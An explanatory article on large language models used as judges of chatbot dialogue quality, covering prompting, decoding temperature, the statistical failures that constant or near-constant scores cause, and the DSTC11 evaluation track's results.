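# Large language models as zero-shot and few-shot judges of dialogue quality, and the problem of constant scores

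## How a language model is asked to rate a conversation

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbot developers use these models to write replies and, increasingly, to grade them. They give a model a conversation, name a property such as relevance or grammatical correctness, and ask for a number. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. A judge needs no task-specific training and is much faster than a panel of human raters, but that does not guarantee that its ratings are informative.

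Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of a chatbot writes better English. She has a judge rate the grammaticality of 500 responses from each version on a scale from 1 to 5, and every response gets a 5. Perhaps neither version made a mistake, or perhaps the judge gives a 5 to anything that looks like English. The scores fit both explanations equally well, so she has learned nothing about her chatbots.

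In one track of the eleventh Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC11), a 2023 research competition, teams built automatic raters for chatbot conversations, and the organisers compared the results with human ratings. A team from Charles University in Prague prompted language models to score four qualities, but submitted random numbers for grammaticality. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team did this because the model had predicted "uninformative constant scores". Random numbers also carry no information about grammar, so the team lost little by using them.

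### Many good replies to one remark

Older automatic methods compare a chatbot's response with a reference reply, usually the one a person gave in the original conversation. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the response's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the response is too short. ROUGE comes from summarisation, and its common form finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Two good replies to a remark may share no words, unlike two good translations of a sentence, which usually share many.

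*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a sensible chatbot reply that gets a BLEU score of 0. One speaker asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a film. The reference reply turns down the film and proposes something active, while the chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing.

Liu and colleagues had 25 volunteers rate 100 responses from Twitter conversations and 100 from a technical help forum, then correlated the ratings with BLEU scores (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation). The version of BLEU that uses single words and pairs reached 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on the help forum. When the volunteers were split at random into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95. People largely agreed on which replies were good, but BLEU scores mostly didn't reflect their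 judgments. The four-word version of BLEU gave nearly constant scores, with only four responses above a billionth.

Later data look no better. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) reports an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of only 0.17 for BLEU and 0.15 for ROUGE over six dialogue datasets. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.88 for BLEU on another test set, so higher BLEU scores went with lower human ratings. Collecting several reference replies for each remark helps somewhat, but nobody can collect all the acceptable ones.

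In their survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) call human evaluation the gold standard because people can rate a response without a reference. But human evaluation is slow, and six professional annotators spent a month on the Chinese conversations in DSTC11, at a cost of about 6,200 US dollars. A language model is appealing as a judge because it can also rate a response without a reference, by reading the conversation and the response directly.

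### Turns, dialogues and qualities

A judge can rate one response (turn-level rating) or a whole conversation (dialogue-level rating). In *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) write turn-level rating as a function f(c, r) → s, where c is the context (the conversation so far), r is the response and s is the score. In dialogue-level rating, the judge reads the whole conversation and gives it one score.

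In either case the score concerns a single quality. DSTC11 used four at turn level:

- appropriateness: the response suits the preceding dialogue;
- content richness: the response is informative, with long sentences that mention several things or carry conceptual or emotional words;
- grammatical correctness: the response is free of grammatical and semantic errors;
- relevance: the response stays on the topic of the immediately preceding turns.

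At the dialogue level, the organisers asked about coherence, likeability, informativeness and overall quality. The qualities rated vary with the purpose. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that call software tools during a conversation, has its judge rate consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

These definitions are loose. The one for grammatical correctness includes semantic errors, which most people would not call grammar. *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat* (Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2023) includes two short conversations that the Charles University team rated by hand. In one, a speaker who has just explained that pets would get in the way of travelling then claims to have dogs and cats and to take them on trips. That last response got a 2 for grammar, although its only formal fault is missing punctuation, so the contradiction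 seems to have lowered the score. In the other conversation, all four turns got a 5 for grammar, which shows that human ratings can be constant too, at least over a short stretch.

Mendonça and colleagues point out that "coherence" means a connection to the previous sentence in some datasets, a common theme in others, and readability in others. A judge that follows one definition will disagree with raters who followed another, even if neither makes a mistake.

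### One rating, step by step

The text that a user gives a language model is its prompt. A minimal prompt for a judge could look like this:

```
Rate the response below for grammatical correctness.
Grammatical correctness: the response has no errors of spelling,
word form or sentence structure.
Use a whole number from 1 (many errors) to 5 (no errors).
```

Conversation so far: [earlier turns]
Response to rate: [response]

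Grammatical correctness score:
```

For each response, a script fills the two slots in square brackets and sends the prompt to the model. The prompt ends where the score belongs, so a number is the natural continuation.

The instruction can be very short. Mendonça and colleagues tried several prompts for ChatGPT, and the best had only two sentences. One was a request to evaluate the response from 1 to 5 on a named quality, given the context, and the other was "Provide a single score and nothing else."

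That prompt names the quality but does not define it. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) adds a paragraph of criteria and a list of evaluation steps that the model itself wrote beforehand. The prompt in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) lists what counts as a grammar error, including missing spaces between words, wrong capitalisation and any non-English characters.

Five-point rating scales are common, but Lin and Chen tried 0 to 5 with one decimal place and 0 to 100 in whole numbers, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* uses 1 to 10. The prompt often explains only the two ends of the scale. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) describes a 1 for informativeness as a response that only repeats the conversation so far, and a 5 as one with appropriate and correct information. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a prompt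 for comparing a response with a reference that also explains only the ends. Both prompts leave the model to infer what a 2, 3 or 4 means.

The prompt may also contain a few examples that people have already rated. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call a prompt with such examples few-shot and a prompt with only instructions zero-shot. The examples are part of the text the model continues and do not change its parameters. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples help mainly by showing the task and the form the answer should take, and even examples with wrong answers can help. Plátek and colleagues tried two ways of choosing examples. They either put the same two rated responses in every prompt or searched a store of rated conversations for those most similar to the one being rated.

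A developer who wants scores for four qualities can call the model four times or ask for all four scores at once. Lin and Chen ask for all the scores in one call, and the model returns them in JSON, a standard format of labelled fields that programs can read. Plátek and colleagues mostly ask for each score separately, because the open models they use have trouble keeping to a structured format. *ToolTurns* also makes one call per quality.

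Finally, the script has to extract a score from the model's output, which may be a single digit or may include reasoning. *Sampling More, Getting Less* asks for an explanation before the scores, and in *ToolTurns* a brief justification accompanies each score. Mendonça and colleagues searched the output for an integer. When ChatGPT rated every response in a conversation instead of giving the one overall score they had asked for, they took the average. If it continued the conversation instead of rating it, they asked again until they got a score.

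Plátek and colleagues had the same problem, more severely, with their open models, which often mistook part of the conversation for an instruction and wrote the next turn. When the script found no usable score, the team entered a 3. This may help explain the case from the competition, where the organisers reported constant scores but the team, in its own paper, attributed the random numbers for grammatical correctness to output that was malformed in most cases. Both accounts may well be true. If most outputs were unreadable and each was replaced with a 3, the scores would have been nearly constant regardless of how the model rated grammar. Gao and colleagues regard unreadable output as a problem of early models that has largely disappeared in more capable ones. With a small or old judge, it is still worth checking the raw output before blaming the judge for constant scores.

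### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single digit is normally one token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next one.

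The judge's rating is the token that follows "score:". Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 0.70, "4" a probability of 0.25 and "3" a probability of 0.05. The program can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and print a 5. It can also draw a token at random according to these probabilities, in which case it prints a 4 about a quarter of the time.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

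| Temperature | "5" | "4" | "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. High temperatures spread probability towards unlikely tokens. The lecture notes *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) include a passage generated at temperature 3 that starts with a professor on a phone and soon becomes nonsense about Moscow.

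People who build judges usually want the same answer every time, so they set the temperature low. Mendonça and colleagues set it to 0 and still saw scores vary slightly between runs, with a mean deviation of 0.018. The variation is substantial at 0.7. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten scores for each response at that setting, and at least one score in five differed from the response's most frequent score.

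Greedy decoding makes scores repeatable, but it can produce a column of identical scores even when the model's probabilities differ from response to response. If "5" has a probability of 0.70 for one response and 0.95 for another, greedy decoding prints a 5 for both.

### Checking the judge against people

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers have people rate the same items and compare the two sets of scores. The usual measure is a correlation. With xᵢ for the judge's score on item i, yᵢ for the human score (often an average over several raters), and x̄ and ȳ for the two means, Pearson's correlation is

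$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation is high when items that lie above the judge's average also lie above the human average, and by proportionate amounts. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, where the lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on. It measures only how well the two orderings agree. DSTC11 computed Spearman's correlation for each quality and ranked the teams by the average. Uniform harshness affects neither measure. A judge that gives every response exactly one point less than people do still has a correlation of 1 with them.

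The table below illustrates particular values, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and that the human ratings average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The middle column gives the chance that the judge and people put two random responses in the same order, which would be 50% by coin-flipping. The last column gives the expected human rating, with the typical error, for a response that the judge scores one standard deviation above its own average.

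| Correlation | Pairs in the same order | Expected human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 3.2, give or take 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3.5, give or take 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.8, give or take 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the judge ranks pairs of responses barely better than chance, and a plot of its scores against human scores shows no visible pattern. Even BLEU's correlation of 0.36 on Twitter looked like random noise to Liu, Lowe and colleagues when they plotted it. At 0.5, the plot shows a visible trend, and the judge can tell a good batch of responses from a poor one if the batches are large, but it misorders one pair in three. At 0.8, the points lie close to a line, and individual scores start to be informative.

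How closely a judge can be expected to match human ratings depends on how consistent those ratings are. The six annotators of the Chinese data in DSTC11 correlated at 0.79 on average for adequacy and 0.67 for fluency. For the English data, the organisers recruited workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace, and they note that agreement would have been close to random without a pool of workers they already knew. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), on practice conversations for medical students, had two people rate each of 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence. Their agreement with each other was about zero on all three. The judge's Pearson correlations with the average human score were 0.08, 0.46 and 0.76 respectively, but its Spearman correlation for coherence was only 0.45. With so few dialogues, one or two unusual ones can change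 a Pearson correlation substantially, and when raters disagree this much, it is hard to say what a correlation with their average score means.

Both measures also require the judge's scores to vary. In the developer's example, all thousand scores are 5, so every xᵢ equals x̄ and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

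## What a constant score does to the usual statistics

If a judge gives every dialogue the same score, its Pearson correlation with human ratings is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. A correlation of 0, by contrast, means that the judge's scores vary but have no linear relation to the human ratings. For constant scores, SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, prints a warning and returns NaN ("not a number").

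Spearman's correlation fails in the same way. Tied items each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so 100 identical scores all get rank 50.5, and the ranks have no spread either. SciPy returns NaN here too.

Undefined correlations are easy to miss when many correlations are averaged. In machine translation, researchers often correlate automatic scores with human ratings separately for each source sentence and then average the results. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, point out that sentences with constant scores drop out of that average. They rounded one metric's scores into a few equal-width buckets, which created ties among translations of similar quality. The average correlation rose by a large margin because difficult sentences, whose scores had become constant, no longer counted. Treating each undefined correlation as 0 would keep those sentences in the average,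 but it would also penalise a metric for ties where people saw no difference either. Anyone who averages correlations over conversations faces the same choice, and should at least report how many were undefined.

### One response can decide the correlation

Suppose people rate 90 of 100 responses good and 10 flawed. A constant judge calls all 100 good, so its correlation with the human ratings is undefined. A near-constant judge calls 99 good and one flawed.

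For two-valued ratings, Pearson's formula reduces to

$$r = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where a is the number of responses that both the judge and people mark down, b the number that only the judge marks down, c the number that only people mark down, and d the number that both call good. If the near-constant judge picked one of the flawed responses, then a = 1, b = 0, c = 9 and d = 90, and the correlation is 90/298.5, or 0.30. If it picked a good response, the correlation is −10/298.5, or −0.03. Spearman's correlation gives the same two values.

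So a single response changes the result from "some relation to human ratings" to "none". A judge that marks down only one response can reach at most 0.30 here, because the best it can do is pick a flawed one. SciPy gives no warning about this judge, because its check for nearly constant input only detects differences about the size of rounding errors.

### Kendall's tau and the treatment of ties

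Kendall's tau compares responses two at a time. The 100 responses form 4,950 pairs. People prefer one response in 900 of these pairs and rate both the same in the other 4,050. A pair is concordant if the judge and people prefer the same response, and discordant if they prefer different ones. Every version of tau subtracts the number of discordant pairs from the number of concordant pairs, but the versions treat ties differently. SciPy computes τ-b by default. Organisers of an annual machine translation workshop introduced three more versions, which Deutsch and colleagues label by year (2010, 2013 and 2014).

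With the formulas that Deutsch and colleagues collected, the example gives these values:

| Statistic | Treatment of ties | Constant judge | Marks down one flawed response | Marks down one good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-a | divides by all pairs | 0 | 0.02 | −0.002 |
| τ-b | adjusts for ties on both sides | undefined | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| τ-10 | counts the judge's ties as errors where people have a preference | −1 | −0.80 | −1 |
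| τ-13 | ignores every tied pair | undefined | 1 | −1 |
| τ-14 | counts the judge's ties as neither right nor wrong where people have a preference | 0 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Pairwise accuracy | counts a tie as correct if people also tied | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The same constant judge gets −1, 0 or no value, depending on the version of Kendall's τ. A single response can move τ-13 from a perfect score to the worst possible one.

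Deutsch and colleagues prefer pairwise accuracy, which is always defined and gives a judge credit for a tie when people also rated the pair as tied. But the constant judge still scores 0.82, because most pairs in the example are ties. They also suggest splitting the figure up. Of the 900 pairs in which people have a preference, the constant judge ranks none correctly, and the near-constant judge ranks at most 90 correctly.

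The choice of statistic matters a lot for prompted language models. In the same study, a GPT-4 judge tied 70% of pairs of English-to-German translations, while COMET-22, a metric trained to output decimal scores, tied 1.3%. Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie calibration to make the comparison fair by treating small differences in a metric's scores as ties. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later work that found tie calibration unreliable.

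### Agreement and kappa when most responses are good

The constant judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100 responses. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall shares of "good" and "flawed" labels but assigned them at random. For the constant judge, pₑ is 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The near-constant judge has a kappa of 0.17 with 91% agreement if the response it labeled "flawed" was in fact flawed, and −0.02 with 89% agreement if that response was good.

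A useful rater can still have a kappa near 0. When one label dominates, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can bring kappa close to 0, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality, although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

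For this reason *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which are less sensitive to one label being very common. But these can rate a poor judge too highly. The constant judge scores 0.80 on PABAK and 0.89 on AC1, although it caught none of the 10 flawed responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures, which is safer than reporting only one kind. The number of flawed responses caught is clearer than any of these coefficients.

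In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with experts' preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. The judges matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. The match rate also leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie. For the judge with the highest kappa, chance agreement would have to be 69% to account for the gap, but it should be about a third with three roughly balanced outcomes.

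### The most that the scores can tell

Entropy measures how unpredictable a set of scores is. If a share pₖ of the responses gets score k, the entropy in bits per response is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The human labels in the example have an entropy of 0.47 bits, the near-constant judge's scores 0.08 bits and the constant judge's scores 0.

These figures limit how much information the scores can carry about the human ratings. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) gives the standard definition of this quantity, called mutual information, as the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains once the other is known. The remaining entropy cannot be negative, so a judge's scores cannot carry more information than their own entropy. The near-constant judge could therefore supply at most about a sixth of the information in the human labels. It supplies 0.034 bits per response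 if it picked a flawed response and 0.0015 if it picked a good one.

Converting the scores afterwards cannot raise this limit, because a conversion cannot separate responses with the same score. The model may still have assigned different probabilities to the possible scores for each response, and *TrustJudge* (2025) shows how printing only the most probable score discards that difference.

High entropy is no guarantee of quality, of course. The Charles University team's random grammar scores had plenty of it.

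*JudgeSense* (2026) measured the entropy of 25 judges' answers on several tasks and found that no judge was close to constant. The lowest entropy was 0.88 bits, on a task where judges chose between responses. When rating coherence from 1 to 5, thirteen judges used all five scores and the other twelve used four.

Counting the scale points used can mislead, because a score given once counts as much as one given thousands of times. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) therefore also computes an effective number of scores, 1/Σpₖ², which is one divided by the chance that two randomly drawn scores are equal. A DeepSeek judge scoring from 0 to 100 used 37 different values, but four of them made up 70% of its scores, and its effective number was 7. The near-constant judge in the example uses both available labels, but its effective number is 1.02.

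### No spread, an offset, or noise

A judge can disagree with people because its scores don't vary, because it is harsher or more lenient throughout, or because its scores change from run to run. Some common statistics confuse these faults. Suppose people gave each of the 90 good responses a 5 and each of the 10 flawed ones a 3. The constant judge gives every response a 5. A harsh judge gives every response one point less than people did. A noisy judge gives the human score nine times out of ten and otherwise swaps 5 and 3, at random on each run. On average, the results are:

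| | Constant judge | Harsh judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with people | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Average score minus human average | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Standard deviation (people: 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with people | undefined | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Same score on a second run | 100% | 100% | 82% |

Exact agreement does not distinguish the constant judge from the noisy one, and kappa does not distinguish the constant judge from the harsh one. Other checks can identify all three. The constant judge's scores have a standard deviation of zero, the harsh judge's average is lower than the human average, and the noisy judge's scores change on a second run.

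The faults also need different remedies. Adding one point to every score fully corrects the harsh judge's scores. Averaging many runs corrects the noisy judge's scores, which approach 4.8 for good responses and 3.2 for flawed ones. Neither remedy corrects the constant judge's scores.

Perfect repeatability is a poor reason to trust a judge. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated their verdicts but favoured the response in one position about 63% and 69% of the time, respectively.

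Noise can also look worse than it is when the responses are similar. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score 58 responses 50 times each on a ten-point scale. Differences between responses accounted for only 55% of the variance in scores, and variation between runs accounted for the rest. A single score had a margin of error of ±1.2 points. But Yagubyan had deliberately chosen pairs of strong responses, and the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4. If the responses had differed with a standard deviation of 2 points, differences between them would have accounted for 92% of the variance with the same noise.

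### Models that separate the judge from the responses

Psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology and education, has models for separating a rater's habits from the quality of the work. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied one to 17 language models that rated 1,600 news summaries. Their many-facet Rasch model predicts the odds of one score against the next lower score:

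$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The terms are the quality of summary i, the severity of rater r, the difficulty of scoring high on quality dimension d, and the threshold between the two scores. The model's estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37 with estimates from human ratings. The deviations it could not explain correlated at only 0.09, so people and language models had trouble with different summaries.

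This model accounts for an offset by giving a harsh judge a high severity, but it handles a constant judge badly. Severity is the only property of a judge in the formula, so a judge that gave everything a 5 would come out as infinitely lenient. Cong and colleagues checked that the language models as a group used all five scores, but that check would not reveal one constant judge among the 17.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a model with an extra term for how sharply a judge's scores respond to quality. This term would be near zero for a judge whose scores vary but do not follow quality. But the model can only be fitted to scores that occur, so with a constant judge there is again nothing to estimate.

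Choi and colleagues also calculated the reliability of each of seven judges, meaning the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error. For the understandability of dialogue responses, reliability ranged from 0.34 to 0.53, below the 0.7 they treat as the lowest acceptable value. They attribute low reliability to the model being fundamentally unfit to judge.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability also depends on how much the responses differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied.

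Zhu's objection seems right, and it applies to understandability, which the judges rated yes or no. If nearly all the responses were understandable, even an excellent judge would have a low reliability. The same data show why an offset needs a separate check. Haiku credited answers with an average of 0.46 items too many, but its totals still correlated at 0.92 with the key.

### Why averages per chatbot can still look sound

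Suppose 10% of one chatbot's responses are flawed and 30% of another's. A judge catches one flaw in ten and never marks down a good response. Over 1,000 responses from each chatbot, it marks down about 10 from the better one and 30 from the worse one. That difference is well beyond chance, so the judge ranks the chatbots correctly. But given one good response and one flawed one, it calls both good nine times out of ten. Over all 2,000 responses, its scores have a correlation of only about 0.29 with people's.

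Averaging works here because small amounts of information add up over many responses, so it cannot rank the chatbots if the judge gives every response the same score. It also requires the judge to miss about the same share of each chatbot's flaws. If the judge detects only spelling mistakes and the worse chatbot spells well, the averages will be wrong however many responses it rates.

Correlations over a mixed set of responses can overstate a judge's ability to compare responses for a related reason. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 user requests on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. Much of this correlation came from differences between requests, since some requests led to poor responses from every system. Among responses to the same request,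 the correlation was 0.27.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same request tied 67% of the time. When it scored two responses differently, it ranked them correctly in 68% of cases, but counting each tie as a coin flip lowers its accuracy to 55%. Its highest-scored response was the best of the four 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

### A minimum report for any judge

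Five figures are enough to reveal a constant or near-constant judge. For the judge that marked down one flawed response out of 100, they are:

- the distribution of its scores, as a histogram: 99 good and 1 flawed;
- the number of scale points used: 2 out of 2, with an effective number of 1.02;
- the share of the commonest score: 99%;
- the spread of the human ratings: 90 good and 10 flawed, a standard deviation of 0.30 if good counts as 1 and flawed as 0;
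- the correlation with human ratings, with a 95% confidence interval: 0.30, from 0.11 to 0.47 by the usual formula.

The spread of the human ratings belongs in the report because a low correlation may only mean that the responses were similar in quality. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Its correlation with the human ratings is 0.80 if those ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 0.37 if their standard deviation is 0.3 points.

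Confidence intervals for the correlation can mislead when scores are this lopsided. The usual formula assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and here it seems to rule out a correlation of zero, even though a judge that marked down one response at random would pick a flawed one 10% of the time. Another common method, the bootstrap, recomputes the correlation on many random resamples of the data. About 37% of those resamples would leave out the only response marked down, making the correlation undefined, and nearly all the others would give a positive value.

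With so few low scores, it is better to also report the share of flawed responses that the judge caught. This judge caught 1 out of 10, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%. If it had caught 10 out of 100, the interval would be 5% to 18%.

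## Comparisons with human ratings of chatbot conversations

The dialogue evaluation track of DSTC11, a 2023 competition, compared several judges with the same human ratings. It had two tasks, the first of which tested automatic raters in English, Spanish and Chinese. The second used paraphrased English responses to test whether a rater's scores depend on a response's meaning or only on its wording. The Charles University team, which submitted random numbers for grammar, entered the second task.

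Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues gave the teams about 390,000 conversations between people for training, and more than 35,000 human ratings of single turns for development. The test conversations involved chatbots such as ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3. The organisers did not tell teams which chatbot had written what, and released the human ratings only after the deadline, so nobody could tune a prompt to them. The test set for the multilingual task had 4,839 turns. Plátek and colleagues give the size of the test set as 130,000 turns, but that figure matches a Chinese development set in the organisers' overview.

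The organisers' baseline, AM-FM, needs no prompt. It averages the response's similarity in meaning to the sentence before it and the response's probability in context under a GPT-2 language model. The table gives average Spearman correlations with human ratings over the four turn-level qualities (appropriateness, content richness, grammatical correctness and relevance) in the paraphrase task.

| Entry | Average correlation |
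|---|---|
| Lisbon: ChatGPT combined with smaller models | 0.4890 |
| Lisbon: ChatGPT's ratings of the four qualities combined | 0.4756 |
| Lisbon: ChatGPT's ratings used directly | 0.4427 |
| Charles University: ChatGPT with retrieved examples | 0.4190 |
| Baseline | 0.3387 |
| Lisbon: smaller models only | 0.3320 |
| Charles University: regressor on model embeddings | 0.1742 |
| Charles University: open models with fixed prompts | 0.0807 |

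### Three entries from Prague

The Charles University team built three judges in two weeks. The first used fixed prompts, each with the same two rated examples, which the team tried on open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. The submission used OPT-30B for appropriateness and relevance, Tk-Instruct for content richness, and random numbers for grammatical correctness. Its correlation with human ratings averaged 0.0807 across the four qualities. Random numbers should have a correlation near 0, so the other three qualities averaged only about 0.11.

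Plátek and colleagues put this down mainly to unreadable output. A simple calculation shows what it costs to enter a 3 for each failure. Suppose a share p of the outputs is readable, failures have nothing to do with quality, and the readable scores average 3. Then

$$r_{\text{submitted}} = \sqrt{p}\; r_{\text{readable}}$$

If a quarter of the outputs are readable, a correlation of 0.40 drops to 0.20. It drops further, to 0.15, if the readable scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, because every failed response then gets a score below that average.

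Most outputs for grammatical correctness were malformed. Using random numbers at least gave a correlation to average with the other three, whereas the correlation would have been undefined if every score had been 3.

The second entry tried to avoid unreadable output. The team reasoned that a model might represent the quality of a response internally even when it fails to print a number. So they trained four small neural networks to predict human ratings from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes while it processes and writes text. This method gives every response a score. But the training ratings came from several datasets with different scales, one of which ran from 0 to 2.2, and the team did not convert them properly. They blame this mistake for the poor test-set result of 0.1742, which is therefore weak evidence against the method.

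The third entry used ChatGPT with rated examples retrieved for each response, and came second among the teams. Its correlation for grammatical correctness was 0.402, so the human grammar ratings were predictable to some degree, and the trouble with the first entry lay in the open models or their prompts. (A revised prompt and a newer version of ChatGPT later reached 0.61 for appropriateness.)

### Better at comparing chatbots than responses

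The test set mixed responses from seven sources. Plátek and colleagues calculated their best judge's correlations separately for each:

| Source | Appropriateness | Relevance | Content richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.488 | 0.361 | 0.452 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 0.383 | 0.287 | 0.303 |
| ChatGPT | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3 | 0.091 | 0.007 | 0.242 |
| DSTC10 Persona | 0.803 | 0.968 | 0.216 |
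| DSTC10 Topical | 0.300 | 0.401 | 0.200 |
| ESL | 0.199 | – | – |
| NCM | 0.061 | – | – |

For appropriateness, the correlation is higher over the whole test set than within six of the seven sources. The judge correctly rated ChatGPT's responses as good overall, but its scores hardly distinguished the better ones from the worse ones. The team concluded that such judges are usable for comparing systems but not single turns, especially turns by strong chatbots.

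I would add two qualifications, as any reader of the table should. 

ChatGPT's responses were mostly good, so the low correlation may only mean that people gave them similar ratings. Assuming the judge's errors were equally large everywhere, the correlation would fall from 0.488 for the whole set to 0.122 for ChatGPT's turns if the human ratings of those turns had about a fifth of the spread. That could happen if people gave nearly every ChatGPT turn the top mark.

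The figure for the whole test set also needs qualifying, because it pools human ratings made on different scales. Ratings for ESL and NCM ran from 0 to 1, while the others ran from 1 to 5. Responses from ESL and NCM therefore land at the bottom of the pooled human ranking however good they are, and a judge that happens to score them low appears to agree more closely with the human ratings. The 0.968 for DSTC10 Persona also looks too high, and probably comes from a small number of turns.

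### Practice data that did not match the test

None of the development data had ratings for exactly the four target qualities, so the team converted existing ratings with rules of thumb, for example by combining two related ratings into one. They also made their own ratings of 156 turns from a practice set the organisers had released early, and used these to choose models, prompts and settings.

These turns were quite different from the test set, although Plátek and colleagues had assumed the two were similar. Most of the test responses came from BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT, and the human ratings of appropriateness were distributed differently from the team's own. The judge's scores bunched at the ends of the scale on the practice turns but not on the test set. A developer who checks a judge for constant scores on one set of conversations therefore can't assume that the result applies to another.

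Even a perfectly matched set of 156 turns would have given only a rough estimate, since a correlation of 0.40 on that many turns has a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.52. The team also thinks it lost accuracy by choosing settings based on appropriateness alone, when the ranking depended on all four qualities.

### The winning entry from Lisbon

The Lisbon team combined ChatGPT's ratings with scores from smaller models, most of which it had trained itself. One of these was trained to distinguish normal sentences from sentences with shuffled, missing or repeated words. Another distinguished the real next response from a random one, and a third predicted how engaging a reply was. The team also used an existing language model, without further training, to measure how predictable the reply's words were. For each quality, the team took a weighted average of all these ratings and scores,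 giving more weight to those that had correlated better with human ratings on the development data.

Mendonça and colleagues spent about a day on prompts for ChatGPT and months on the smaller models, yet ChatGPT's ratings alone scored 0.4427, compared with 0.3320 for the smaller models. Their two-sentence prompt contained no examples, but it did slightly better than the Charles University prompt, which included retrieved examples.

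Combining ChatGPT's ratings of the four qualities raised the average from 0.4427 to 0.4756. Some of that gain may come from breaking ties, because whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 give many responses the same score, and a weighted average of four such ratings can take many more values.

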